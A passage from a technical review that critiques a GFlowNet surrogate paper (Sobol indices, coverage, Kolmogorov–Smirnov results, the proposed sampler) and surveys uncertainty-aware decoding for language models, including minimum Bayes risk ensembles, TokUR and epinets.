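These shares are Sobol indices. A first-order index includes only a coordinate's effect on its own, and is 0.78 for m₁ and 0.14 for m₂. A total-order index also includes every interaction involving that coordinate, and is 0.86 for m₁ and 0.22 for m₂. Total-order indices can add up to more than 1 because they count each interaction once for every coordinate involved.

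The indices are meant to show which part of the uncertainty about the reward matters for which decision. In the example, data that determined m₁ would remove most of the uncertainty about this step, while data about m₂ would remove little. But a coordinate found by PCA mixes all of a proxy's outputs, so it may not correspond to anything a chemist could measure separately, such as the effect of one ingredient.

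### The first experiments

In the 2025 version of the paper, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues tested the surrogate on four small problems. In one, the network starts in the middle of a plane and takes five steps, and the reward depends on where it ends up. The reward has two hills whose centres shift slightly between versions of the reward. Four numbers describe the positions of both centres, so this problem needs no compression. In the last steps, some trained networks headed for one hill and some for the other, and the surrogate reproduced this split. A grid problem with 625 versions of the reward gave a similar result. The networks differed in whether they stopped at certain squares, because a square could have a high reward in one version and a middling one in another.

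The third problem is to find the formula sin(x) + 2 − x from noisy data, using nine symbols. Each network got data with different noise, described by two coordinates. The fourth problem is to search for causal graphs with five variables, using the method of Deleu and colleagues. Each network got a different set of 100 observations from the same true graph, so the networks' disagreement reflects the uncertainty that remains after 100 observations. Each problem had 250 networks for fitting and another 250 for testing.

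In the graph problem, building the true graph takes seven actions, and the network chooses each from 26 options, so a single trajectory requires 7 × 26 = 182 polynomials. Each polynomial has degree 7 in two coordinates, which gives it 36 terms. The 250 networks were ample for polynomials of this size.

The evidence for a match in these experiments consists of plots comparing the surrogate's probabilities with those of the test networks. The plots also include a small neural network that Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues trained as a substitute for the polynomials. Its predictions were often too close to the average, so it understated how much the policies vary. *Quantifying policy uncertainty in generative flow networks with uncertain rewards*, a short conference version of the work, covers only the graph problem and this comparison.

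### Reactions, molecules and proteins

The revised paper has three larger experiments, and a fourth that is meant to stand in for language models. Its supplement gives these settings:

| Experiment | Networks for fitting | Networks for testing | Training episodes | Polynomial degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 50 | 100 | 3,000 | 3 |
| Protein network | 30 | 50 | 3,000 | 5 |
| Molecular design | 30 | 50 | 2,000 | 5 |
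| "LLM" network | 30 | 50 | 100 | 5 |

The chemical experiment uses the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, in which a palladium catalyst helps join a molecule containing nitrogen to a ring-shaped one. The flow network builds a recipe by picking one of 4 catalysts, one of 3 bases, one of 16 aryl halides (the ring-shaped ingredient) and one of 24 additives, in that order. The dataset contains the measured yields of 4,599 recipes. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues trained each proxy on 30% of them and each flow network on one proxy's predictions.

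They measure a step's uncertainty by D, the total variance of the policy at that step. D was about 71 for the catalyst and 179 for the additive, so they conclude that the choice of catalyst is robust and the choice of additive is fragile.

The word "robust" doesn't fit these numbers. A probability can't have a variance above 0.25, so D must be the variance of log-ratios. If 71 is the sum of the variances of the three log-ratios that describe four catalysts, each has a variance of about 24 and a standard deviation of about 4.9. A change of one standard deviation then multiplies or divides a catalyst's odds by about 130. If 71 is the average variance, the factor is more than 4,000.

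Even the ranking of the two steps depends on how D handles the number of options. If D is a sum, the additive's 179 is spread over 23 log-ratios, or about 8 each, compared with 24 each for the catalyst. The choice of catalyst would then be less stable per option. Log-ratios also exaggerate changes that hardly affect the output. An additive whose probability falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ contributes a change of about 9, although the network practically never picks it in either case. And if the reference action becomes a hundred times less likely, every other log-ratio at that step rises by 4.6. The variance of the probabilities would be a safer guide to what the sampler will do.

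In the molecular-design experiment, the network assembles a molecule from a core, a linker that connects parts of the molecule, and smaller groups that decorate it. D was about 28 for the linker and between 14 and 18 for the decorations. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues say this reverses the usual assumption that the core structure is robust and the decorations are fragile. The gap is at most a factor of two, and the comparison has the same problem with the number of options at each position.

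The third experiment uses the Sachs network of 11 proteins, on which Deleu and colleagues tested their causal graphs. The arrows of one signalling chain, the MAPK cascade, differed in sensitivity from the arrows around PKA and PKC, two proteins that act on many others. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues suggest that biologists could use these sensitivities to decide which proteins to disturb in their next experiment. In the abstract they list this among three real-world tasks, but according to the supplement, they generated the data with a linear model that follows the arrows of the published diagram and has random strengths. The sensitivities therefore describe a simulation and can't show biologists which arrows remain uncertain given the real measurements.

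### A small recurrent network in place of a language model

The experiment labelled "LLM" uses a GRU with 64 hidden units, not a large language model. A GRU is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers as its memory. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues say that computing limits kept them from a full-scale test, and they leave models with billions of parameters to future work.

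The paper argues that the small formula problem has the same structure as the larger problem of training a language model. A language model can be trained as a flow network whose reward comes from a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of its reasoning. The reward model learned from limited human judgements, so its scores are uncertain in the same way as the noisy data in the formula problem. The analogy describes the problem reasonably well, but it provides little evidence about whether a few coordinates can summarise the mistakes of a real reward model.

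On a 17-token arithmetic task, the surrogate's 95% intervals contained only 68% of the test networks' probabilities. In another version, the network picks one of ten reasoning strategies at each of five steps. The surrogate for this version was fitted to 15 networks and tested on 25. Its polynomials have two coordinates and degree 5, so each has 21 coefficients, six more than the number of networks used to fit them.

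The Sobol indices of the strategy experiment show a strong interaction between the two coordinates. At the first step, the coordinates explain 46% and 9% of the variance on their own, and their interaction explains the other 45%. At the later steps, the interaction explains 62% to 65%, so most of the uncertainty there can't be assigned to either coordinate alone, which is what the indices were meant to do. The same is true of the small grid problem, where the average total-order indices of 0.89 and 0.74 imply an interaction of 63%. With 21 coefficients and 15 networks, part of the interaction in the strategy experiment may be an artefact of the fit.

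The "LLM" networks trained for only 100 episodes. The revised versions of the small problems also cut training, from 20,000 episodes to 400 for the grid and from 10,000 to 500 for the formula. Networks trained this briefly can differ because of their random starting weights as well as their rewards. More training would remove the disagreement caused by the starting weights, but more data about the reward would not.

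### How well the polynomials match real networks

In the revised abstract, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues report coverage of 0.97 to 1.00 at the 95% level "across the dominant steps". Coverage for the additive step was only 0.77. By their own measure, that step has the largest variance in the chemical experiment, so it seems it should count as dominant.

In a comparison of four ways to compress the proxies, all four have a coverage of at least 0.98 on the same chemical task. But if one of the four steps has a coverage of 0.77, the average over the steps can't exceed 0.94, even if the other three are perfect. The two sets of figures must therefore come from different fits or measure different things. The comparison also used 30 networks for fitting instead of 50, so one would expect its coverage to be lower.

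High coverage is also weak evidence by itself. An interval from 0 to 1 would contain every probability, and a coverage of 1.00 at the 95% level suggests intervals that are too wide. A stricter check compares the full distribution of the surrogate's outputs with that of the test networks. For this, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions. The results were poor:

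| Experiment | Action and step pairs tested | Pairs with no detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid | 25 | 1 |
| Plane with two hills | 20 | 3 |
| Formula | 63 | 0 |
| Chemical reactions | 47 | 0 |

They reply that the test reacts to any departure from the normal distribution they assume for the coordinates, and they treat coverage as the main check. But the test isn't that sensitive here. With 100 test networks and a correction for 47 comparisons, it detects a difference only if the gap reaches about 0.2, for example if 50% of the surrogate's values but only 30% of the real networks' values fall below some level. All 47 pairs in the chemical experiment had a gap about this large or larger.

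Too few networks and too few coordinates could both explain this. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues derive a minimum number of networks for accurate Sobol indices:

L ≥ P + 4Pσ² log( Kd / δ ) / ( D_min ε² )

P is the number of terms, σ² the variance of the noise in the networks' log-ratios, K the number of log-ratios, d the number of coordinates and D_min the smallest variance that the polynomials should explain. With enough networks, the indices should be within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ. For the chemical experiment, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the calculated minimum is 57 networks. The experiment used 50, a shortfall that the paper calls marginal.

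But the 56 terms already account for 56 of the 57 networks. For the rest of the formula to add only one more, the noise variance would have to be about two millionths of the signal variance. If it were 1%, the minimum would be about 5,200 networks. The formula also gives a lower minimum than its proof supports. The proof uses Markov's inequality, which gives a bound that grows with Kd/δ and the number of steps, while the formula contains only the logarithm of Kd/δ.

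The noise is unlikely to be that small, because PCA discards most of the variance between the proxies. In the comparison of compression methods, five PCA coordinates kept 45% of it. The other 55% can still affect the policies, but the polynomials can't represent it, so it acts as noise. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, kept 99.6%. But with only 30 proxies to learn from, it could have done so by memorising them, so the result would need to be checked on proxies it hadn't seen.

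Coverage stayed between 0.98 and 0.995 whether the coordinates kept 45% of the variance or nearly all of it. So coverage hardly depends on how well the coordinates describe individual rewards, and instead measures whether the polynomials produce a wide enough spread of policies overall. A sampler that updates its beliefs about the reward needs the right policy for each reward, which is a stricter requirement.

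The account of the protein experiment is inconsistent about the polynomial. The listed settings include degree 5, which means 21 terms even with only two coordinates. But the stated minimum is 10 networks, and the minimum can't be smaller than the number of terms. Two coordinates at degree 3 would give 10 terms. The experiment's 30 networks exceed both numbers, but at degree 5 that is fewer than 1.5 networks per coefficient. The checks on the chemical experiment have a similar conflict. The caption's recommended settings are 20 networks, degree 5 and two coordinates, but the plots above it are marked with a minimum of 57 networks, degree 3 and five coordinates.

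Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues also state that they verified four of their five theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs, but the verified statements give no assurance that the surrogate is accurate. Two are the standard facts that softmax probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The third is supposed to bound the polynomial's error, but the Lean proof shows only that some number exists below the bound, which is true of any bound. For the fourth, on how uncertainty passes through the network, the proof shows only that some positive number is no larger than a given positive number. The fifth theorem, which limits how far the probabilities can move when the scores change, has more content, but its proof is unfinished.

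### Other surrogates, and the time they save

The revision compares the polynomials with a small neural network and a Gaussian process, which predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones.

| Surrogate | Error, reactions | Error, proteins | Fitting time, reactions | Fitting time, proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 0.153 | 0.016 | 0.006 s | 0.026 s |
| Neural network | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.34 s | 0.69 s |
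| Gaussian process | 0.027 | 0.017 | 2.0 s | 37 s |

On the reactions, the neural network's error is about a quarter of the polynomials' error, and the Gaussian process's error is less than a fifth of it. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues nevertheless describe the neural network's advantage as slight and the Gaussian process's accuracy as comparable. The result also reverses the first version's finding that polynomials did better than a neural network. A likely reason is that there are fewer networks than coefficients.

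The three methods have similar errors on the proteins, but those errors may not show whether any of them is accurate. Each step has 111 possible actions. If the error is the average difference in probability per action, it can't exceed 2/111, or about 0.018, so 0.016 would be close to the worst possible result. If it is a difference in log-ratios, 0.016 is excellent.

The polynomials fit hundreds of times faster than the Gaussian process, but this saves at most 37 seconds, while training the ensemble takes about half an hour. The paper's larger speed-ups, about 14,000 times for the reactions and 8,000 times for the proteins, compare that half-hour with the time to fit the polynomials and draw 10,000 policies, which is 0.13 seconds for the reactions and 0.23 seconds for the proteins. Every surrogate needs a trained ensemble, so the polynomials don't avoid the half-hour, but drawing further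 policies afterwards takes almost no time.

Polynomials have the advantage that their Sobol indices come directly from the coefficients, but Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues note that Gaussian processes also allow an analytical calculation. One can also estimate the indices by simulation with any surrogate that evaluates thousands of policies in a second. Because the Gaussian process is more accurate, it would be the better starting point for the reactions.

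### The proposed sampler

So far the surrogate only describes a policy. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues also propose an algorithm that would use it to generate, but they don't test it. At each step, the sampler would do the following:

1. Draw several sets of reward coordinates from their current distribution.
2. Evaluate the polynomials for each set, which gives several versions of the action probabilities.
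3. Choose an action by majority vote among these versions, or by their expected value.
4. Update the distribution of the coordinates when outcomes become known.

Suppose a step has two actions and a single coordinate m, and the log-odds of the first action are 0.5 + 1.2m. If the sampler draws −1, 0 and 1 for m, the log-odds are −0.7, 0.5 and 1.7, so the first action has probabilities of 0.33, 0.62 and 0.85 in the three versions.

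The expected value is the average, 0.60, so the sampler picks the first action 60% of the time. In a majority vote, each version votes for its more likely action. The first action wins two to one, so the sampler always picks it.

Voting defeats the purpose of a flow network because it removes the aleatoric variety that the sampler should keep. Suppose the reward were known exactly and m were 0. There would be no epistemic uncertainty, and the sampler should pick the first action 62% of the time. The vote would still pick it every time, and voting at every step would produce the same object again and again. Voting also removes any effect of epistemic uncertainty that doesn't change which action wins.

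In a milder version, each draw would sample an action from its own probabilities and vote for it. With the three draws above, the first action would win 66% of the time. But the majority becomes more certain with more draws, so the number of draws, which should only affect the precision of the calculation, would determine how varied the output is.

Averaging keeps the variety, but the uncertainty then has little effect. The sampler picks the first action 60% of the time, compared with 62% if m were known to be 0. Doubling the coefficient of m from 1.2 to 2.4 would change the three versions' probabilities to 0.13, 0.62 and 0.95, but would only lower the average to 57%. The sampler passes the test of whether disagreement changes the step just taken, but disagreement only moves the probabilities slightly towards one half. The sampler neither seeks nor avoids uncertain actions. Drawing fresh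 coordinates at each step also averages over the uncertainty per step, which can produce objects that fit none of the plausible rewards.

### Whether this is Thompson sampling

Like Thompson sampling, the proposed sampler draws from a distribution over rewards and updates it on outcomes. But it combines several draws by vote or average before acting, whereas Thompson sampling acts on a single draw. The method in *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* also keeps its draw for the whole trajectory. The proposed sampler would become a form of Thompson sampling if it drew one value of m before the first step, used the surrogate's probabilities for that value until the object was finished, and updated the distribution on the result. In the example, it would still pick the first action in 60% of objects, but the later steps of each object would follow the same version of the reward.

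A single round doesn't require a surrogate, because the sampler could draw one of the 50 trained networks and follow it, without any error from the polynomials. The surrogate becomes useful after an update, when the data favour a small region of rewards that contains only one or two of the trained networks. It can then supply policies for rewards between those used in training, if it is accurate there.

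The update needs an outcome that carries information about the reward, and the sampler's own choices carry no such information. For a chemical recipe, the obvious outcome is a measured yield. Suppose the rewards at m = −1, 0 and 1 predict yields of 20%, 50% and 80% for the finished recipe, and a laboratory measures 70%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. Bayes' rule changes the weights of the three values of m from one third each to about 0.003, 0.34 and 0.66. In the next recipe, the average probability of the first action rises from 0.60 to 0.77.

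This calculation uses the yield that each value of m predicts, but the polynomials give only policies, so the sampler would also have to turn coordinates back into a reward. PCA allows this approximately, but the five coordinates kept only 45% of the variance, so a measurement could easily be inconsistent with every reward they can represent. The update would then put its weight on whichever wrong reward best matched the measurement.

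The yield is also known only after the recipe is finished and tested. The distribution of the coordinates therefore stays the same while the sampler builds one object, unless it can observe something partway through. When writing code, for instance, it might test the first half of a program before writing the second, but it can't test a recipe when it has chosen only the catalyst.

### Leaving the fitted trajectory

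The polynomials describe the policy only along a trajectory chosen in advance, and a sampler confined to that trajectory can't generate anything new. If the trajectory uses the first catalyst and the sampler picks the second, the polynomials for the base no longer apply, because the networks may assign a higher probability to a different base with that catalyst.

In the chemical experiment, the problem could be solved by fitting polynomials at every point where the network has to choose an ingredient. There are 1 + 4 + 12 + 192 = 209 such points, and one trajectory covers four of them. Fitting them all would require about 4,800 polynomials instead of 47, which would take less than a second at the reported speed. This would have been an easy way to test the proposed sampler, and since the yields of nearly all recipes are known, the test could also have simulated the updates.

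The number of partial graphs on 11 proteins is far too large for this. The sampler could instead run all the trained networks at each new point and fit new polynomials to their probabilities, but the surrogate was meant to avoid running the whole ensemble at every step. A neural network that takes both the partial object and the coordinates as input could cover every point. It would in effect be a flow network that takes the reward as an input, similar to the one Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner trained for different levels of risk.

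This difficulty is more severe for text, because almost every passage a language model writes is new after a few words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sampler would need 49,999 polynomials for the next token and another 49,999 for the one after it.

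## Language models that average over uncertain weights while decoding

Fitting polynomials for every possible next token is impractical, but a sampler can instead run several plausible versions of the language model. It can average their probabilities at each token, or have each version generate a whole text and then choose among the texts. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on translations, summaries and other short texts.

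### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Decoding means turning a model's probabilities into a text. The most probable string is often a poor text, and a single random draw may be an unlucky one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which comes from machine translation, chooses the string that is most similar on average to everything the model might have written:

y* = the y′ that maximises Σ p(y | x) u(y, y′)

Here x is the input, the sum runs over all possible strings y, and u measures how similar two strings are. Computing this sum exactly is infeasible, so in practice the model generates a few dozen candidates, and a program compares every pair and selects the candidate with the highest total similarity. Duplicates stay in the pool, so strings that the model generates more often count for more.

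Suppose a model translates a sentence three times, as "The meeting is on Tuesday", "The meeting takes place on Tuesday" and "The meeting is on Thursday". The similarity is 0.8 between the first and second versions, 0.7 between the first and third, and 0.5 between the second and third. Adding up each version's similarity to the other two gives 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2, so the first version is chosen.

All three candidates come from one set of weights, so the rule ignores the possibility that those weights are wrong. Daheim and colleagues replace p(y | x) with its average over a posterior on the weights. Suppose a second, equally plausible model generates "The meeting is on Thursday" twice and "The meeting takes place on Thursday" once. If we pool all six candidates and score the new pairs the same way, "The meeting is on Thursday" gets 4.0 and "The meeting is on Tuesday" gets 3.4, so the choice changes.

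The method has three versions. In the pooled version, as in this example, each model generates its own candidates and the program compares them all with one another. The within-model version compares each candidate only with others from the same model, then adds up the scores of any string that several models generated. In the token-level version, the models generate each candidate together, averaging their predictions at each step, and the program compares the candidates as usual.

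The first two versions generate candidates with per-sample commitment. Disagreement between the models affects which candidate the user sees, but not the tokens in any candidate, so by the test at the start of the report these versions use uncertainty after sampling. Only the token-level version uses it during sampling.

The within-model version also has a weakness. If a model writes the same wrong sentence every time, that sentence gets the highest possible score, whatever the other models write. This version rewards consistency within each model, while the pooled version also rewards agreement between models.

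### A posterior from one training run or four

Daheim and colleagues got the posterior by training with IVON, an algorithm that learns a mean and a variance for every weight in about the same time as ordinary training. They then built one ensemble from four draws from the Gaussian learned in a single run, and another from the means of four separate runs, which takes four times as much training.

The model is Gemma-2B, which has 2.5 billion weights, fine-tuned by training a low-rank adapter with about 920,000 weights. The table shows results for the pooled version. ROUGE-1 and BLEU measure overlap with texts written by people, so higher scores are better. For the last task, lower scores are better.

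| Task | One model, ordinary training | One model, IVON mean | Four draws, one run | Four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 19.93 | 19.73 | 20.89 | 21.24 |
| Turkish–English translation (BLEU) | 14.75 | 15.27 | 15.66 | 15.63 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-1) | 33.63 | 33.04 | 33.39 | 33.37 |
| Dialogue summaries (ROUGE-1) | 46.47 | 46.17 | 46.40 | 46.71 |
| Restaurant descriptions (ROUGE-1) | 67.88 | 68.74 | 69.36 | 69.56 |
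| Rating sentence similarity (error) | 0.330 | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.269 |

Comparing the IVON mean with the four draws is the fairest test of weight uncertainty, since both come from the same training run and use the same number of pairwise comparisons. The draws are better on all six tasks, though the gains are small outside translation. Part of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the change of training algorithm, which cut the error on the similarity ratings by 0.046, while the draws cut it by only another 0.013. On news summaries, ordinary training with a single model still gave the best ROUGE-1 score.

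Before decoding, Daheim and colleagues divided the variance learned in fine-tuning by 100 because this worked better. The four draws therefore lie ten times closer to the mean than the trained posterior implies, and their spread is partly a setting chosen for quality and no longer an estimate of how uncertain the weights are.

### Matching the computation

Daheim and colleagues also trained smaller translation models from scratch, with up to 261 million weights. In these experiments, the single model gets as many candidates as the pooled ensembles, so readers can separate the effect of using several models from the effect of having more candidates. All figures are BLEU scores.

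| Models | Candidates | German–English, random sampling | German–English, beam search | English–German, random sampling | English–German, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 20 | 33.69 | 35.90 | 23.37 | 27.56 |
| One model | 40 | 34.53 | 36.07 | 24.30 | 27.53 |
| Four draws, pooled | 40 | 34.59 | 35.78 | 24.31 | 27.52 |
| Four runs, pooled | 40 | 36.03 | 38.30 | 24.70 | 28.99 |
| Four draws, token-level | 20 | 33.62 | 35.94 | 23.44 | 27.75 |
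| Four runs, token-level | 20 | 34.61 | 38.56 | 23.95 | 28.98 |

Four draws from one run did no better than one model with the same number of candidates, while four separate runs gained 0.4 to 2.2 points in the pooled version. In fine-tuning, the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally well. Daheim and colleagues suggest this is because a posterior over a small adapter may be easier to learn than one over all the weights, and because separate fine-tuning runs may end up in the same region of weight space, since they start from the same base model.

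The token-level version looks less efficient when we count model runs, because all four models must run for every token. Its 20 candidates take as many model runs as 80 from a single model. With random sampling, four separately trained models combined at the token level score only 0.08 points more than one model with 40 candidates on German–English, and 0.35 points less on English–German. With beam search, they still score clearly higher because extra candidates hardly help the single model.

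On German–English with random sampling, combining four runs improves on a single model with the same number of candidates by 1.5 points in the pooled version and 0.9 in the token-level version. With beam search, the token-level version gains more, at 2.7 points against 2.2 for the pooled version. This agrees with Malinin and Gales's suspicion that per-step averaging suits beam search, but English–German doesn't show the same pattern, so it may not hold in general.

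### Gains that any ensemble would give

An ensemble can improve generated text even if it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty correctly, because the models' different mistakes partly cancel and a rule that favours typical candidates rejects unusual ones. Much of the evidence from Daheim and colleagues fits this explanation.

Ensembles whose models' outputs differed more gave better translations. Raising the variance of a one-run posterior made its draws more varied and could improve the results. Combining checkpoints from different stages of a single training run could also improve them, with no extra training. Adding models usually helped, except when they were draws from one run and were decoded with beam search. With random sampling, the token-level version was still improving at 32 draws from one run, while the within-model version stopped improving at four.

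The method also worked with models that don't come from any posterior over a common set of weights. Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, language models from different companies with 7 to 9 billion weights, translated German into English without further training. Daheim and colleagues call such a collection a crude approximation to draws from the unknown posterior. The average single model scored 24.6 BLEU, two models pooled scored 26.7 and three scored 29.1. But the three models wrote 30 candidates against 10 for the single model, so part of the gain may come from having more candidates. The within-model version scored only 26.5 with three models, as one would expect if most of the gain comes from agreement between models. With four fine-tuned runs, however, the within-model version wrote more factually consistent news summaries, scoring 32.9 against 27.4 for the pooled version.

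Averaging may also help by improving calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, tokens given a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Daheim and colleagues expect averaged probabilities to be better calibrated, which could lower the chance of choosing made-up content. An average BLEU score can't show whether gains come from better calibration or from mistakes cancelling out. Comparing gains on familiar inputs with gains on inputs unlike the training data would be more informative, because epistemic uncertainty should matter most on the unfamiliar ones.

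### TokUR

TokUR, which Zhang and colleagues designed mainly for mathematical reasoning, needs no extra training. It makes small random changes to the weights of a finished model:

1. Take the matrices in the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and find the eight strongest output directions of each.
2. Add random noise along those directions, W = W₀ + U′εᵀ, where W₀ is the original matrix, U′ holds the eight directions and ε contains Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.
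3. Run two such altered models on the text so far, and split the entropy of their averaged next-token prediction into its aleatoric and epistemic parts.
4. Add up each part over all the tokens of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues treat the noise as an approximate posterior, but they chose its strength by experiment, and it is the same whether the model was trained on a million examples of a topic or none. With a standard deviation above about 0.2, the uncertainty rises sharply because the altered models no longer behave like the original. TokUR is therefore closer to a test of how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the weights. Predictions that rest on little data may well be more sensitive, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

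### The cost of redrawing the weights

TokUR assumes that the weights change at every token. This makes the epistemic scores easy to add up, but it counts the same disagreement many times. In the earlier two-token example, each token has 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty, so TokUR's sum would be 1.06 bits. The correct figure is 0.74 bits, because the first token already partly identifies the model. A string can't provide more than 1 bit of information about which of two models wrote it, yet for 100 tokens the sum would be 53 bits. Gaussian noise allows more than two models, so the 1-bit limit doesn't apply to TokUR, but it still counts the same disagreement repeatedly.

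The scores therefore grow with the length of the answer, which helps distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. The table gives results for the smallest Llama model tested, which has a billion weights, on 500 competition mathematics problems. Each figure is the probability, in percent, that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. Random scores would give 50.

| Score | Average per token | Sum over the answer |
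|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (no altered models) | 55.4 | 79.4 |
| TokUR, total | 57.1 | 80.6 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 61.6 | 79.7 |
| Length of the answer alone | – | 76.3 |

Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length alone separates them from correct ones almost as well as TokUR does. The paper's main comparison is between TokUR's sums and the log-likelihood averaged per token, which makes TokUR appear to lead by 24 or 25 points. The lead falls to about one point when both are summed. The epistemic score contains some information beyond length, since it beats the log-likelihood by six points when both are averaged per token. But two other confidence measures that use only the original model, Self-Certainty and DeepConf, reach 71 or 72 when averaged.

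Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption with an experiment in which redrawing the weights at every token gave better results than holding them fixed for a whole answer. However, the experiment compared two ways to score answers that the original model had written. The fixed-weight scores may also have been noisier. If that method used two sets of weights per answer, each score depended on a single pair, while redrawing gives 200 pairs for a 200-token answer and averages out much of the noise. The result therefore doesn't show that a sampler would write better text by changing its weights at every token.

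### From ranking answers to steering them

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues decode with the original weights so that they can study the uncertainty estimate separately, and use TokUR's scores only to rank finished answers. When the small Llama model writes 16 answers to each competition problem, picking among them by epistemic score gives 28.3% correct, compared with 26.4% for log-likelihood and 25.6% for a single answer written without random sampling. With 256 answers per problem and a vote among the best-scoring tenth, the figures rise to 39.4% for the epistemic score and 38.6% for log-likelihood, so most of the improvement comes from writing more answers.

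One experiment does let the uncertainty steer the text. It uses particle filtering, a form of the sequential Monte Carlo method described earlier, with 16 partial answers. After each reasoning step, the method tends to copy the answers with low uncertainty and drop the others. More disagreement between the altered models can therefore change what the model writes next, although each token still comes from the original weights. Choosing the best final answer gave these results on the same problems, over three runs:

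| Score that steers the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 26.3% |
| TokUR, aleatoric | 25.2% |
| TokUR, total | 27.9% |
| TokUR, epistemic | 28.9% |

Zhang and colleagues call the gain slight. The 2.7-point gap between the epistemic score and the log-likelihood is about 13 problems out of 500. If the small Llama model also wrote these answers, steering was only 0.7 points better than picking among 16 finished answers. Each round of selection scores the whole answer so far, so an uncertain first step counts against an answer in every round and an uncertain last step only in the final one.

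Other tests give more reason to doubt that the epistemic part is the useful one. With two Qwen models, it was worse than the aleatoric part at detecting wrong answers on all three mathematics benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the scores identify factually accurate text, where missing knowledge should matter most. On average, 52.4% of the facts in the model's texts were correct. This rose to 61.5% in the half of the texts with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty but fell to 45.3% in the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty, so selecting texts by the epistemic score was worse than not selecting at all.

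### Averaging and single draws in a tiny language model

The effect of committing to one set of weights is easier to see in a model where only a small part varies. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (Huang, 2025) includes an experiment with TinyGPT, a four-layer language model trained on tongue twisters and simple sentences. The only part that varies is the output head, the last matrix, which turns the network's features into a score for each token.

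The method places 200 Gaussians around the trained head and draws eight heads from each. It calculates how well all 1,600 fit the data, and adjusts the probability of each Gaussian until the mixture resembles the posterior. The heads themselves never move, so fitting takes little computation. Huang then sets up four ways to write text:

- use the trained head as it is;
- average the probabilities from several drawn heads at every token;
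- average the drawn heads into a single matrix and use that;
- use one drawn head for the whole text.

The second way is per-step averaging and the fourth is per-sample commitment. The third looks like the second, but it averages the heads' matrices and therefore their raw scores. If the features stay the same, this gives the rescaled geometric mean of the heads' probabilities, which favours tokens on which the heads agree. Averaging the matrices may also change little, because the heads lie in all directions around the trained one, so their average will be close to it unless the fit puts nearly all the weight on a few Gaussians.

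One of the two planned comparisons measures how well each method predicts the next token, which gives averaging a built-in advantage over single draws. Suppose two heads give the correct token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their log losses (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69. The loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average loss of its members, even if the heads differ only by noise. To show that the posterior is useful, averaging has to beat the trained head, and preferably also heads with random noise of the same size.

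Next-token scores also can't measure whether the parts of a longer text fit together. To assess this, Huang plans to continue a prompt with each method, read the results to compare their variety, and record the entropy at every token. Entropy at single tokens can't measure how the parts fit together either, so the evidence about whole texts would come mainly from the reading.

Even using a single draw for a whole text may not make TinyGPT's predictions consistent. If the noise in the head is equally strong in all directions, as it is within each Gaussian when the Gaussians are round, a draw shifts a token's score by an amount that depends on the features of the text so far. The correlation between the shifts at two points in a text equals the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. If these vectors are nearly perpendicular, the shifts are almost independent, and keeping one head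 for the whole text has nearly the same effect as drawing a new one at each token. A head that favours Lyon as somebody's birthplace in one sentence may therefore favour Turin in the next.

### Bayesian adapters and epinets

Bayesian low-rank adapters can change many layers of a model, so sampling their weights may affect how the model processes the whole text as well as its final scores. BLoB and TFB, described by Zhang and colleagues, keep one of an adapter's two thin matrices fixed and give every number in the other a Gaussian distribution. BLoB learns the means and variances during fine-tuning. TFB starts from a finished adapter and searches for the largest variance it can use.

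According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have tested these methods mainly on questions with a few fixed answers. A model can answer such a question with one token, so per-step averaging and per-sample commitment give the same probabilities. Good results on these questions are evidence that the averaged probability is accurate, but they don't show which rule to use for longer text. The fine-tuned Gemma models of Daheim and colleagues are an exception, because each draw was a complete adapter that generated whole translations or summaries.

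An epinet, the added network that turns one policy into a family of policies through a random index, could be used in a decoder in the same two ways, with one index for the whole text or a new one at every token. As with a variable output head, the large base network has to run only once per token, because its features don't depend on the index. If the epinet is small, the sampler could compare a hundred variants at each token with little extra computation, then update the weight it gives each one. This would produce the same mixture of texts as committing to one index per text, and would also show at each step how much the remaining variants disagree.

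In the closest experiment described so far, Muhammad and Lahlou added an epinet to a small Transformer, but the model generated strings of parentheses for a known reward. A useful test on real text would be to question a model about facts that are rare in its training data and check whether the variants disagree. All the variants would share the base network's features, so if those features don't distinguish two obscure people, every variant could give the same wrong birthplace.

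## Language models that predict sets of tokens

A language model can also represent uncertainty about its own probabilities without averaging over several sets of weights. It does this by assigning some of its probability to sets of tokens rather than single tokens, without specifying how that probability is divided within each set. The mathematics comes from the theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed as an alternative to Bayesian probability.

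Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the model puts 0.5 on {a}, 0.3 on {a, b} and 0.2 on {a, b, c}. These numbers, called masses, can't be negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. The 0.3 on {a, b} supports "a or b" without favouring either token.

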